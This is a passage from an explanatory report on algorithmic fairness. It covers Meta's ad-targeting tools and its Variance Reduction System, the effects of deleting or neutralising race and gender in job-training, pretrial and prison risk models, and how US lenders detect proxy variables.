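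Deleting variables could increase a racial skew, possibly because an algorithm without age and gender has to measure similarity more by online behaviour, which may correlate more closely with race. Nobody outside Facebook can check this without knowing the remaining inputs.

### An employer's list, and the delivery of the ad

Sapiezynski and colleagues also imitated an employer that wants to recruit people like its current staff, using Facebook as the employer. They generated 12 million possible email addresses ending in "@fb.com", and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they made a second list from random US phone numbers, which also matched 11,000 users. They built a Special Ad audience from each list and ran a generic job ad to both at the same time, with the same budget.

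Men made up 88% of the ad's audience with the employee list and 54% with the random one. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48% of the first audience and 15% of the second. Facebook reported that 63% of its employees were men, so the first audience was considerably more male than the workforce. This could happen because the tool selects the users most similar to a list without having to match the list's mix of men and women. This was a single experiment with one employer, and other workforces might produce smaller differences.

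Sapiezynski and colleagues believed Facebook had implemented Special Ad Audiences correctly, and they did not accuse it of breaking the settlement. They thought the skew was to be expected after deleting only a few variables from a system with so much other data.

A balanced audience would not have guaranteed balanced delivery, because Facebook chooses which eligible users see an ad, partly by predicting who will find it relevant. With the same Special Ad audience of random users, men made up 54% of the people who saw a generic job ad, 66% for an ad for jobs in artificial intelligence, and 28% for an ad for supermarket jobs. Removing gender, age and postcode from the audience tool could not affect this step. Sapiezynski and colleagues suggested that, until someone found a better solution, Facebook should withdraw both audience tools for housing, employment and credit ads and stop optimizing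 the delivery of those ads.

### Measuring the audience and adjusting the bids

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over the targeting and delivery of housing ads, and the two sides settled the same day. ProPublica described the case as the federal government's first challenge to algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied wrongdoing but agreed to pay a $115,054 penalty and to stop using Special Ad Audiences for housing ads by the end of the year. It also agreed to develop a Variance Reduction System (VRS), which would make the people who saw each housing ad more similar to the people eligible to see it.

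The VRS measures outcomes instead of deleting inputs. For each group g, it compares two shares. The eligible ratio Eg is the group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to people in the advertiser's chosen audience. (Counting ads instead of people gives more weight to heavy users.) The delivery ratio Dg is the group's share of the times this particular ad appeared, which advertisers call impressions. The variance is half the sum of the differences, ignoring their signs:

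variance = ½ × Σ |Eg − Dg|

Suppose the eligible ratios for an ad are 20% Black, 20% Hispanic, 50% white and 10% other, but 12% of its impressions go to Black users, 18% to Hispanic users, 60% to white users and 10% to others. The differences are 8, 2, 10 and 0 points, and the variance is half their sum, or 10%. This is the share of impressions that would have to move, in this case from white users to Black and Hispanic users, for the two distributions to match. It is unrelated to variance in statistics.

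Meta takes users' gender from their profiles but has to estimate their race. It uses Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), a method developed at the RAND Corporation that combines a person's surname and address with US census statistics. In simplified form, the calculation is

P(race | surname, ZIP) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(ZIP | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the race. The second is the share of that race's national population who live in the ZIP code. In an invented example, 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and the ZIP code is home to 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 3 in 10,000 Black Americans. Multiplying the two terms for each race gives a white-to-Black ratio of 0.6 to 1.2, so someone with that surname in that ZIP code has a two-thirds probability of being Black. The formula assumes that,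 among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. It will often be wrong about individuals, but some errors cancel out in totals. Meta runs the formula on batches of viewers, adds random noise to protect their privacy, and keeps totals for each ad.

The VRS can then adjust bids in the auctions in which ads compete for a place on a user's screen. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) built the system at Meta and describe it in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*. A model called the controller uses a numerical summary of the user, and whether each group's share of the ad's impressions is too high or too low, to determine whether to adjust the advertiser's bid. An adjustment changes the ad's chance of winning. The controller's training rewarded impressions to underserved groups and penalized impressions to overserved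 ones.

The controller never receives a user's gender or race, so it has to learn from the summary which users are likely to belong to an underserved group. Redundant encoding makes this possible, and also explains why Special Ad Audiences changed so little. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the VRS achieves its goal, the effect is the same as using the attributes directly.

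The Justice Department announced that, by the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce the variance for sex to 10% or less on 91.7% of housing ads, and the variance for estimated race to 10% or less on 81.0%. These targets applied to ads with at least 1,000 impressions. An outside reviewer, Guidehouse, recalculated the results from totals that Meta supplied and got the same figures as Meta. This confirmed Meta's arithmetic, but Guidehouse ran no test ads and had little means of checking the totals.

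### An outside test of the system

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran each test ad twice, once labelled as a housing ad, which turned the VRS on, and once without the label. Real housing ads must carry the label, so they used six ads for other things: a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product. Each ad ran for one day on a $20 budget. They repeated every test on three sets of North Carolina voters, separately for race and gender, which gave 36 pairs of ads.

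The variance for race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the VRS, but with it fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. There was less to correct for gender, because the variance was below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs even without the VRS.

Imana and colleagues did not know Meta's eligible ratios, so they estimated them from the average delivery of their own VRS ads. Comparing the ads with their own average may make the VRS look better than it is. But the raw figures for the hair product also show an improvement. Black users received 60–65% of its impressions without the VRS and 43–44% with it. Even if the correct share were 50%, as in the lists that Imana and colleagues uploaded, the gap would have fallen from 10–15 points to 6–7.

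With the VRS on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, both groups being compared lost viewers. This is an example of levelling down, in which the gap narrows but nobody in the underserved group gains. The settlement did not rule this out, because its targets concern only each group's share of impressions. For example, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a gender variance of zero if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience.

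Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, regardless of its number of impressions. The race target would allow 19% of ads to be exempt. Imana and colleagues calculated that exempting the largest 19% in a sample of 2024 political ads would leave 78.9% of impressions outside the limit. They did not show that Meta had done this with housing ads.

Meta had voluntarily extended the VRS to employment and credit ads, for which the settlement set no targets. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its impressions still went to Black users, close to the share without the VRS.

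A simpler method was to split the $20 equally between Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and run a separate campaign for each group. In most tests this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. So some of the VRS's extra cost comes from Meta's design rather than the goal of a balanced audience. However, splitting the budget this way means explicitly targeting people by race and gender, which housing advertisers on Meta's platforms are not allowed to do.

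### After the agreement

The agreement's four-year term was due to end on June 27, 2026. As of November 2025, the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* contained no request to extend the term or end it early, and no later extension appears to be public. It is unclear whether the VRS is still running in late 2026, and Meta does not appear to have announced whether it would keep the system.

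The limits on targeting have outlasted the first tool built to comply with them. Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, its rules for advertisers as updated in May 2026, still prevent US housing, job and financial ads from targeting people by gender or ZIP code, and fix the age range at 18 to 65 and over. They also bar these ads from using Lookalike Audiences. The rules do not mention the VRS.

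## Job-training and other public-service models: when deleting the attribute helps

Deleting several variables from Facebook's audience tool barely changed the audiences, but the tool still had a huge amount of other data on each user. Many public agencies hold much less, so deleting just the protected attribute might do more for them. In *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021) tested deleting the attribute on four policy problems, partly because policymakers they worked with kept suggesting it.

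### Four policy problems

In each problem, a model ranks cases by risk, and an agency that can't help everyone starts at the top of the list. Lamba and colleagues worked with public bodies on three of the problems. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to people likely to return to jail. San José, California, wanted to inspect its most dangerous apartment buildings sooner, and El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students likely to drop out. The fourth used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where US teachers raise money for classroom supplies. The researchers imagined a program that would help the projects least likely to reach their funding goal.

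They trained many kinds of models on data from earlier years and tested them on later years. They chose models by precision, the share of selected cases that had the predicted outcome. Then they deleted the protected attribute and repeated the process. To measure the outcome gap, they divided one group's true positive rate (here, the share of people in need whom the model selects) by the other's. They used this rate because selected people get help, so the worst mistake is missing someone who needs it. When the models received the attribute, the two groups' rates differed by 30% to 100%.

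| Problem | Predicted outcome | Attribute deleted | Number of features | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education crowdfunding | Project not funded within 4 months | Poverty level | 319 | Gap somewhat smaller |
| Student outcomes | Student doesn't return next year | Age relative to grade | 220 | Gap somewhat smaller, precision moderately lower |
| Housing safety | Violation within a year | Median income | 1,657 | No change |
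| Inmate mental health | Jail booking within 12 months | Race | 3,465 | Gap somewhat larger |

Deletion didn't close the gap in any of the four problems. Only one of them involved race and none involved gender, so the results are better evidence about deletion in general than about deleting race or gender.

The gap shrank in the two problems with the fewest features, which would make sense if larger datasets contain more substitutes for the attribute. In San José, for instance, the model still received house prices and census data, which probably reveal a lot about an area's income. But four problems are too few to establish a pattern, and Lamba and colleagues did not measure how well the remaining features predicted the attribute. They suggest that an attribute can also help a model find people in need within the disadvantaged group. That could explain why the gap widened in Johnson County,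 though they did not test this. Removing gender from Reid and O'Callaghan's simulated hiring model eliminated a correction of this kind.

Changing the mix of groups and outcomes in the training data was no more reliable. Some versions helped in the same two problems, but none produced a fair model in the other two. Separate cut-offs for each group, set so that the model found the same share of people in need in both, worked in all four. They removed most of the gaps and hardly affected precision. However, they require the agency to use each person's group when it makes decisions, which people who delete the attribute usually want to avoid.

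### Equally accurate models with different gaps

Results like these have given deletion a poor reputation among researchers. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025), a survey, calls it "generally insufficient" because of proxies. Höltgen and Oliver (2025), in *Reconsidering Fairness Through Unawareness From the Perspective of Model Multiplicity*, agree that deletion can't guarantee fairness, but argue that it often narrows the gap in acceptance rates with almost no loss of accuracy.

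Höltgen and Oliver's argument relies on model multiplicity, which means that many models can be about equally accurate and still make different decisions. This happens because some outcomes are hard to predict. If someone has a 48% chance of repaying a loan, rejecting them is right 52% of the time and accepting them is right 48% of the time. Two models can disagree about thousands of such people and have almost the same accuracy. If most of those people belong to one group, the models will have very different outcome gaps. US law calls a model that serves the same purpose with a smaller gap a less discriminatory alternative, and Höltgen and Oliver argue that deleting the attribute is sometimes an easy way to get one.

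Höltgen and Oliver argue that an accurate model's scores may merely reflect differences that already exist, as defenders of using protected attributes often say, but that the decisions based on those scores do not. In a calibrated model, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 70% have the predicted outcome. Their toy example has four equally common types of people, with success rates of 40%, 40%, 55% and 70%. A model that gives each type its true rate is calibrated, and with a cut-off at 50% it accepts only the types with rates of 55% and 70%.

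The example has no groups, but suppose the first two types make up one group and the last two another. Their success rates are 40% and 62.5%, a gap of 22.5 points. The model accepts nobody from the first group and everybody from the second, so the gap in decisions is 100 points. Now suppose the first and third types differ only in their group, and so do the second and fourth. A model that cannot see the group has to predict each pair's average success rate, 47.5% or 55%. It is also calibrated, but it accepts half of each group, so the gap in decisions disappears. Deleting the attribute lowers accuracy from 61% to 54%. The loss would be smaller if more people had success rates close to 50%.

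Logistic regression, a common choice for public-service models, is especially likely to widen a gap when it receives the attribute. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

The curve is steepest at 50% and flattens towards 0% and 100%. If group membership is an input, the model subtracts the same amount from z for every member of the disadvantaged group. Subtracting 0.75, for example, lowers a probability of 95% to 90%, but lowers 68% to 50%. People in the advantaged group who score between 50% and 68% therefore pass the cut-off, while people in the disadvantaged group with the same features fail. Training fits this amount to the overall difference between the groups, so it may be too large for people near the cut-off.

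Höltgen and Oliver demonstrated this on census data from New York. They used education alone, and then education and sex, to predict whether people earned at least $50,000 a year. They compared logistic regression with boosted decision trees, which are more flexible and can fit a different gap between men and women at each level of education. The two kinds of model made the same decisions when given only education.

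| Model | Degree men needed | Degree women needed | Men accepted | Women accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | Associate's | Master's | 47.7% | 21.2% | 70.0% |
| Boosted trees, aware | Bachelor's | Master's | 38.9% | 21.2% | 70.3% |
| Either, blind | Bachelor's | Bachelor's | 38.9% | 44.9% | 69.9% |

The blind model and the aware boosted trees disagreed only about women whose highest degree was a bachelor's, who were almost a quarter of the women. The blind model accepted them all, but this lowered accuracy by just 0.4 points, which implies that nearly half of them earned $50,000. The aware logistic model also accepted men with an associate's degree, which widened the gap further and made the model slightly less accurate than the boosted trees. Deleting sex left a gap of 6 points in favour of women, because more of the women had higher degrees.

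Höltgen and Oliver then ran larger tests with many more features. They predicted income and employment from US census data, with over a million people in each dataset, and future employment from the records of 69,372 unemployed people in Switzerland. They deleted sex or race from the US data, and gender or citizenship from the Swiss data. In relative terms, deletion shrank the gap in acceptance rates by roughly 15% to 80%, while accuracy fell by less than 1% or sometimes rose. The reductions in the gap were largest for sex and only about 20% for race.

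### Austria's job-training model

Höltgen and Oliver also examined a model that Austria's Public Employment Service, the AMS, had developed to allocate job training. The model sorted unemployed people into three groups by their chances of finding work: good (A), medium (B) and poor (C). The AMS would offer the expensive training only to group B, on the assumption that this group would benefit most. The AMS published a logistic regression that approximates the model. The regression subtracted 0.14 from the log-odds of finding work for women, enough to lower a 50% chance to 46.5%, and subtracted more for people with care obligations, which were recorded only for women. The model put 5% of women in group C, compared with 3% of men. Its defenders said it followed "the real chances on the labour market".

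Austria never introduced the system nationally. The data protection authority banned it in August 2020, a few months before the planned launch. A federal court ruled in the AMS's favour on 1 September 2025, mainly because advisers could override the model (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). But the ban had forced the AMS to delete everything it had developed. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS ruled out reviving the system.

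Höltgen and Oliver did not have the Austrian data, so they used the Swiss records instead. They trained models to predict whether each person would be employed for at least 6 of the next 24 months, and put anyone with a predicted chance below 25% in group C. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, so some gaps differ slightly from the differences between the rounded shares.

| Model | Men in group C | Women in group C | Gap in points | AUC |
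|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, aware | 1.6% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.680 |
| Logistic regression, blind | 1.7% | 2.0% | 0.2 | 0.680 |
| Boosted trees, aware | 3.9% | 8.3% | 4.4 | 0.700 |
| Boosted trees, blind | 4.5% | 6.1% | 1.6 | 0.697 |

With boosted trees, deleting gender removed almost two thirds of the gap and left the AUC nearly unchanged. The share of men who lost access to training rose, but the share of women who lost it fell by more. The logistic model's gap was already small, and deleting gender reduced it by not much more than the variation between splits. Boosted trees had the wider gap, so replacing logistic regression with a more flexible model would not always solve the problem.

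The same deletion might have achieved less in Austria, because care obligations were recorded only for women and a model that kept this variable could still have identified many of them. The AUC also does not measure whether training would go to the people who would benefit from it, and Höltgen and Oliver acknowledge that predicted risk may be a poor guide to who would benefit.

### Proxies, cut-offs and differences in need

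Even when the data contain no good proxies, deleting an attribute can remove only the part of a gap that comes from the attribute itself. Differences in other features still produce the rest. This may explain the modest results for race in the US data. Ceccon and colleagues found only fairly weak proxies for ethnicity in similar census data. If the same is true of Höltgen and Oliver's data, most of the racial gap probably came from differences in features such as education, which the blind model still used.

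Strong proxies can also cancel out the benefit of deleting an attribute. Deleting sex hardly affected the gap in the older Adult data, where the "relationship" column separates husbands from wives. The newer census data put them in one category. A model that predicted long-term unemployment in Flanders, Belgium, had a similar problem. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model's developers left out sensitive traits, but features such as language skills were highly correlated with them. The model wrongly classed migrants, disabled people and older people as high-risk more often than others. A higher cut-off reduced this disparity.

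Whether deletion helps a group also depends on what an agency does with the scores. Kern and colleagues note that a model like Austria's, which predicts lower chances of finding work for women, would favour women if the agency gave priority to people with the poorest chances. In the Swiss test, such a policy would select 8.3% of women and 3.9% of men with the aware boosted trees. Deleting gender would lower the proportion of women selected to 6.1%, whereas under Austria's policy it gave women more access to training.

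*When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (2024), a later version of the study by Kern and colleagues, found that the choice of policy also affected whether foreigners in Germany were selected for help. They used records of 643,690 periods of unemployment. Non-Germans were less likely than Germans to be selected if the agency helped the 10% or 25% of cases with the highest risk, but more likely if it helped the middle half. Leaving out gender and nationality had almost no effect on accuracy. The best model's AUC on the 2015 data was 0.774 with or without them, probably because the 157 other predictors contained most of the useful information. The study does not report separately how leaving them out affected the gaps in selection.

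Sometimes the attribute contains information about need that the other features lack. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) gives this as a second objection to deletion, in addition to the problem of proxies. In El Salvador, being older than one's classmates is probably a warning sign that a student will drop out, and precision fell when Lamba and colleagues deleted this attribute. But an attribute can improve predictions without being a good reason to deny someone help. If employers discriminate against women, a model that predicts lower chances of finding work for women may be accurate, and an agency that refuses them training on that basis adds to their disadvantage.

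Höltgen and Oliver therefore recommend training one model with the attribute and one without it where possible, and using the attribute only when this is clearly justified. They also warn against deleting attributes by default, particularly in healthcare, where using them may do more good than harm.

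## Pretrial risk scores: training with race and then neutralising it

The main alternative to deleting race or gender is to keep the attribute during training, so that the model does not assign its effect to proxies. The same value is then entered for everybody when the model makes predictions. Unlike separate cut-offs for each group, this does not require an agency to know a person's group when it makes a decision.

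In a linear model, training with the attribute yields estimates of b and g in the rule y = bX − g·s. The neutralized prediction is

bX − g·c

where c is one number for everyone, usually the disadvantaged group's share of the population. A blind model has its guess at the person's group, ŝ, in that place. The guess is higher on average for the disadvantaged group, but c is not, so the penalty can no longer contribute to the gap.

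In the earlier education example, with 2 points per year and a 3-point penalty, setting c at 0.5 gives the prediction 2X − 1.5. The groups average 12 and 14 years of education, so their predictions average 22.5 and 26.5. This 4-point gap comes entirely from education, and the blind model's gap is 4.75. Changing c would move every score by the same amount, which affects how many people pass a fixed cut-off but not how they rank.

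Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this method several years before Žliobaitė recommended it. They illustrated it with data from a US system that predicts which people on unemployment benefit will be out of work for a long time and requires them to accept help with their job search. According to the Upjohn Institute, that system was the first US use of formal statistical models to target employment policy. Pope and Sydnor concluded that their method could eliminate proxy effects without the loss of accuracy that comes from banning contentious variables.

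### Pretrial release in New York City

*Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (Yang and Dobbie, 2020) applied the method to bail. When setting bail, New York judges could legally consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date. The data covered all 1,460,462 arraignments, or first court appearances, in New York City from November 2008 to November 2013. Yang and Dobbie kept the cases of Black and white men who faced a felony or misdemeanor charge, had a bail hearing and were released before trial, since defendants held in jail can't miss court. This left 264,379 cases, 76% of them with Black defendants. Black defendants missed at least one court date in 16% of their cases and white defendants in 10%.

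They chose eleven inputs similar to those of the Public Safety Assessment, a prominent risk score from the philanthropic organization Arnold Ventures that leaves out race, gender, education and neighbourhood. The inputs included age, the current charge, past convictions, past missed court dates and the average income in the county of arrest.

Yang and Dobbie considered removing every input that was correlated with race, but all eleven were, which would have left the model with nothing to use. But in a sample this large, even trivial differences show up as correlations. For example, 10% of white defendants and 9% of Black defendants faced a property charge. Anyone deleting proxies must therefore decide how strong a correlation has to be before it matters. Yang and Dobbie found that the designers of existing risk scores do this haphazardly, with some rejecting education and employment but all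 keeping measures of past crime.

They compared four models:

- The aware model uses the eleven inputs and race.
- The blind model uses the eleven inputs only.
- The averaged model is the aware model with race held at its average value for everyone. Yang and Dobbie call it "colorblinding-inputs".
- The white-trained model learns its weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. They call it "minorities-as-whites".

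In the race-aware model, Black defendants' predicted risk of missing court was 3.5 percentage points higher than that of white defendants with the same inputs. Leaving out race shifted some of this difference onto other inputs. A drunk-driving charge, which was more common among white defendants, lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points in the race-aware model and by 7.2 points in the race-blind one.

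Yang and Dobbie then simulated releasing the defendants with the lowest predicted risk. The table gives the results for release rates of 50% and 70%.

| Model | Black share of those released (50% released) | Black share (70% released) | Missed court (50% released) | Missed court (70% released) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware | 63.61% | 69.01% | 8.35% | 10.13% |
| Blind | 69.49% | 71.83% | 8.38% | 10.20% |
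| Averaged | 70.40% | 72.20% | 8.40% | 10.23% |
| White-trained | 70.29% | 71.75% | 8.42% | 10.29% |

The averaged model released more Black defendants than the blind model, with almost no increase in missed court dates. But deleting race had already achieved most of the change. At a release rate of 50%, deletion raised the Black share by almost 6 points, and averaging added less than 1. Averaging added so little because the eleven inputs were weak proxies for race. Judging from the published averages and coefficients, the blind model retained only about a tenth of the 3.5-point effect of race, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.1.

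Yang and Dobbie estimate that, at this release rate, the averaged model would have released 3,500 more Black defendants citywide over the five years than the blind model, with 76 more failures to appear. Both figures seem to be double what they should be. They match the differences between the models multiplied by all 379,048 cases with a bail hearing, but those differences apply only to the half of defendants whom the model releases. The corrected figures are about 1,700 and 38.

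At the 70% release rate, the share of Black defendants released was slightly smaller with the white-trained model than with the blind one, so white-only training does not always narrow the gap. Its effect depends on how the inputs predict the outcome among white people. In an invented example in the same article, a criminal record predicts missed court dates more strongly for white defendants than for defendants overall. The gap in average predicted risk in that example is 35 points with the blind model, 33 with the white-trained model and 27 with the averaged one.

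### Classifiers, insurance prices and machine learning

Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi (2019), in *Eliminating Latent Discrimination*, adapted the method to classifiers and called it train-then-mask. They trained a model on all the features, then set the protected attribute to the same value for everyone and chose the cut-off that gave the highest accuracy on a separate set of cases. They tested the method with linear classifiers on three familiar datasets. The table shows the gap between groups in the share of people who received a favourable prediction.

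| Dataset | Attribute | Aware | Blind | Train-then-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income | Sex | 17.0 points | 16.3 | 9.2 |
| German: credit risk | Age | 26 | 23 | 19 |
| Compas: reoffending | Race | 35 | 22 | 20 |

Train-then-mask lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with the aware model. Its advantage over deletion was largest on the Adult data and smallest on Compas, as one would expect from the strength of the proxies Ceccon and colleagues measured in the same three datasets. Neutralising an attribute is therefore most useful where strong proxies limit the effect of deleting it. However, much of the improvement on Adult came from levelling down. The share of men with a favourable prediction fell from 24.3% under the blind model to 18.8%, while the share of women rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%.

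Ghili and colleagues prove that train-then-mask preserves the aware model's ranking of people within each group, but only if the model is separable, meaning that it first combines all the other features into one score, in the same way for everyone, and then takes the group into account. A neural network may not be separable. For example, long work experience might raise men's scores but have no effect on women's, so setting everyone's sex to "female" would make experience irrelevant for men too. When Ghili and colleagues used neural networks, train-then-mask still narrowed the gaps between groups but no longer preserved the rankings within them.

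Another option for such models is to run the trained model for each person with the attribute set to each group in turn, then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. In a linear model, this gives the same answer as entering the average value of the attribute. Actuaries call an insurance premium calculated this way a discrimination-free price. Suppose male sports-car owners cost an insurer an average of 600 a year and female owners 400. Half the insurer's customers are men, but men own 90% of the sports cars. A blind model would charge every owner 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 400 = 580, because the car is a good proxy for sex. The discrimination-free price is 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 400 = 500. The insurer then loses an average of 80 per sports-car owner and has to recover it from other customers.

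Some machine-learning methods also choose their own inputs. Yang and Dobbie discuss an objection from the legal scholar Talia Gillis, who trained a lasso, a kind of regression that drops inputs that add little to its predictions. The lasso kept race in some training samples but dropped it in others, which left no race term to neutralise. Yang and Dobbie suggest removing the association with race from each input before training. But if the model also makes its predictions from these altered inputs, the correction is different. In the education example, each group's average would be subtracted from its members' years of education. Two people with 13 years of education, one from each group, would then count as one year above average and one year below, so their scores would differ by 4 points because of their group alone.

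### The federal prison tool

The US Justice Department took the more usual route of dropping inputs when it revised PATTERN, a tool that estimates whether federal prisoners will reoffend. The First Step Act of 2018 required the department to create such a tool. The score affects how soon prisoners can leave, because those with a minimum or low risk can earn an extra five days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programs. The department published a first version in July 2019, invited comments, and then dropped some inputs over concerns about racial disparity. The Department of Justice's *The First Step Act of 2018 Risk and Needs Assessment System* (2020) presents the changes to the tool as a direct result of outside suggestions.

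The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the fourth official review of PATTERN, covered 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The tool predicted reoffending fairly well, with AUCs from 0.745 to 0.776, but it still overestimated the general risk of reoffending for Black, Hispanic and Asian people relative to white people. Earlier reviews had found the same problem in the 2020 version and in version 1.3, which the department introduced in 2022 after reviewers discovered scoring errors. The department also changed the cut-offs between risk levels, which reduced the tool's racial impact but did not stop the overestimates.

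Training PATTERN with race and then neutralising it would probably not help. In New York, Black defendants missed court more often than white defendants with the same inputs, but in the prison data, Black people reoffended less often than white people with the same score. In a linear model trained on data like the prison data, being Black would lower the predicted risk. A model trained without race can keep part of that reduction through proxies. Neutralising race would remove the reduction, raising Black prisoners' scores relative to those of white prisoners. As in Reid and O'Callaghan's hiring simulation, the effect of neutralising an attribute depends on which group the attribute favours.

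The Bureau of Prisons is trying to change the label instead. PATTERN counts any rearrest or return to federal custody as reoffending. In September 2023 the bureau began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a measure based on new convictions. The National Institute of Justice thought this measure might reduce some of the racial differences, but in August 2024 the institute did not know when the data would be ready.

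### Biased arrests and missing outcomes

Neutralizing an attribute removes a penalty that past decision-makers applied directly to a group, but not one they applied through other features. Suppose the people who set the invented scores took nothing off for group membership but awarded 3.5 points per year of education when 2 would have been right. The data would again show a gap of 7 points. A model trained with group membership as an input would learn no group penalty to neutralize, and its predictions would keep the whole gap.

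Arrest data can contain this kind of bias. If police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, residents will have more past arrests and a higher chance of another arrest for the same behaviour. Past arrests will then predict rearrest too strongly even among people of the same race, and the race term will capture only the remaining difference between races.

Yang and Dobbie acknowledge that neither of their corrections fixes errors in the inputs or the label. They suggest that the white-trained model may reduce the problem, since arrests may be a more accurate record of what white people have done. When they predicted rearrest instead of missed court dates and released half the defendants, the white-trained model's effect on the number of Black defendants released was more than twice the averaged model's. But the white-trained model still gives a higher score to a Black defendant whose record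 is longer because of heavier policing.

Another problem is that researchers know outcomes only for defendants whom judges released. If judges were stricter with one group, its released members may be unusually low-risk. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* estimates how detained defendants would have behaved if released, using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, some of whom release more people than others. The paper found that a machine-learning model for New York City discriminated against Black defendants even though its training data did not include race.

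### Whether training with race is lawful

To neutralise race, a developer must use data on race in training. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz list this approach as a possible remedy for proxy discrimination, but in a passage that Yang and Dobbie quote, they write that the process "explicitly discriminates" by membership in a protected group. On that view, it could count as disparate treatment or violate the Equal Protection Clause, which restricts how US governments may classify people by race.

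Yang and Dobbie reply that the law forbids treating people differently because of their race, and that their models prevent this. Two defendants who differ only in race get the same score, and nobody needs to know a defendant's race to calculate it. They point out that courts did not apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, when they allowed governments to collect data on race in the census and to use race in descriptions of suspects. They are more doubtful about separate cut-offs for each race, because those use a person's race in the decision.

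This argument had little practical backing when they made it in 2020, since they knew of no agency that used either of their corrections. It also predates the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in *Students for Fair Admissions*, which struck down race-conscious university admissions. Those universities considered the race of individual applicants, which the averaged model does not do, but the ruling may make courts more suspicious of any use of race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests that lawmakers could instead gradually develop limits on how much an algorithm may rely on proxies. Enforcing such limits would still require data on race, but only to test a model, not train it.

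## Consumer lending: finding and removing proxy variables

US lenders usually delete the protected attributes before training a model, search the remaining variables for proxies, and delete those too. They rarely train a model with race and then neutralize its effect, because most of them believe the law forbids it. The laws behind this approach are the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 (ECOA), which covers all kinds of credit. ECOA prohibits discrimination on grounds that include race, sex, age, marital status and income from public assistance.

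Courts have read both laws as banning disparate treatment and disparate impact, as US employment law does. A lender can't base a decision on a protected attribute even when the attribute makes its predictions more accurate. Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, points out that age and public assistance may well affect a borrower's risk of default, but ECOA restricts their use anyway. A disparate impact case has three steps, which *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) sets out:

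1. The person suing shows that a neutral practice produces unequal outcomes.
2. The lender gives a business justification for the practice.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

Few borrowers reach the third step. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) notes that outside mortgages, applicants seldom have the data on race and sex they would need to prove discrimination, and that nobody had successfully challenged a credit score for disparate impact. Lenders usually don't have these data either, so they estimate race from surnames and addresses, as Meta does for its housing ads.

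### Traffic-light lists

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside suppliers about how lenders check their models. The review usually starts with someone reading the list of variables to look for protected attributes and ask whether each of the other variables has an intuitive connection to creditworthiness. Analysts then check which variables are highly correlated with a protected attribute. Many lenders keep green, yellow and red lists. Models may use green variables, yellow ones need more analysis, and red ones are banned.

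The interviewees had no agreed threshold for when a correlation is too high, and several complained that regulators had never given them one. They also had no agreed definition of a proxy. Gillis describes two definitions in use. Under the broader one, a proxy is any variable that is highly correlated with a protected attribute. Under the narrower one, it is a variable that helps predict default only because it stands in for the attribute. The narrower definition is hard to apply because even a ZIP code, the standard example of a proxy for race, contains information about local house prices.

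People who choose proxies by intuition can also pick the wrong variables. Using data on Boston mortgage applications, Gillis found that the ordinary variables lenders use predicted whether a borrower was Black more accurately than the census equivalent of ZIP codes did. A lender that deleted only ZIP codes would have removed the weaker source of information about race.

### A threshold for single variables

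In November 2026, Sharma proposed judging each variable by its most revealing value or range of values, and included a test that gives lenders a threshold. Upstart, the lending company where Sharma works, paid for the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

For a numerical variable such as income, the lender divides borrowers into ranges, for example ten ranges with equal numbers of people. For a categorical variable, it groups borrowers by category. It then calculates the protected group's share of the people in each range or category and flags the variable if the highest share reaches a threshold T.

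The threshold depends on the group's share of the whole population, p, and on a number B that the lender chooses. B is the strength of evidence the lender requires. It states how many times more common a range must be among members of the group than among everybody else. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the range belongs to the group are B times the odds for the population:

T / (1 − T) = B × p / (1 − p)

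Solving for T gives

T = B·p / (1 − p + B·p)

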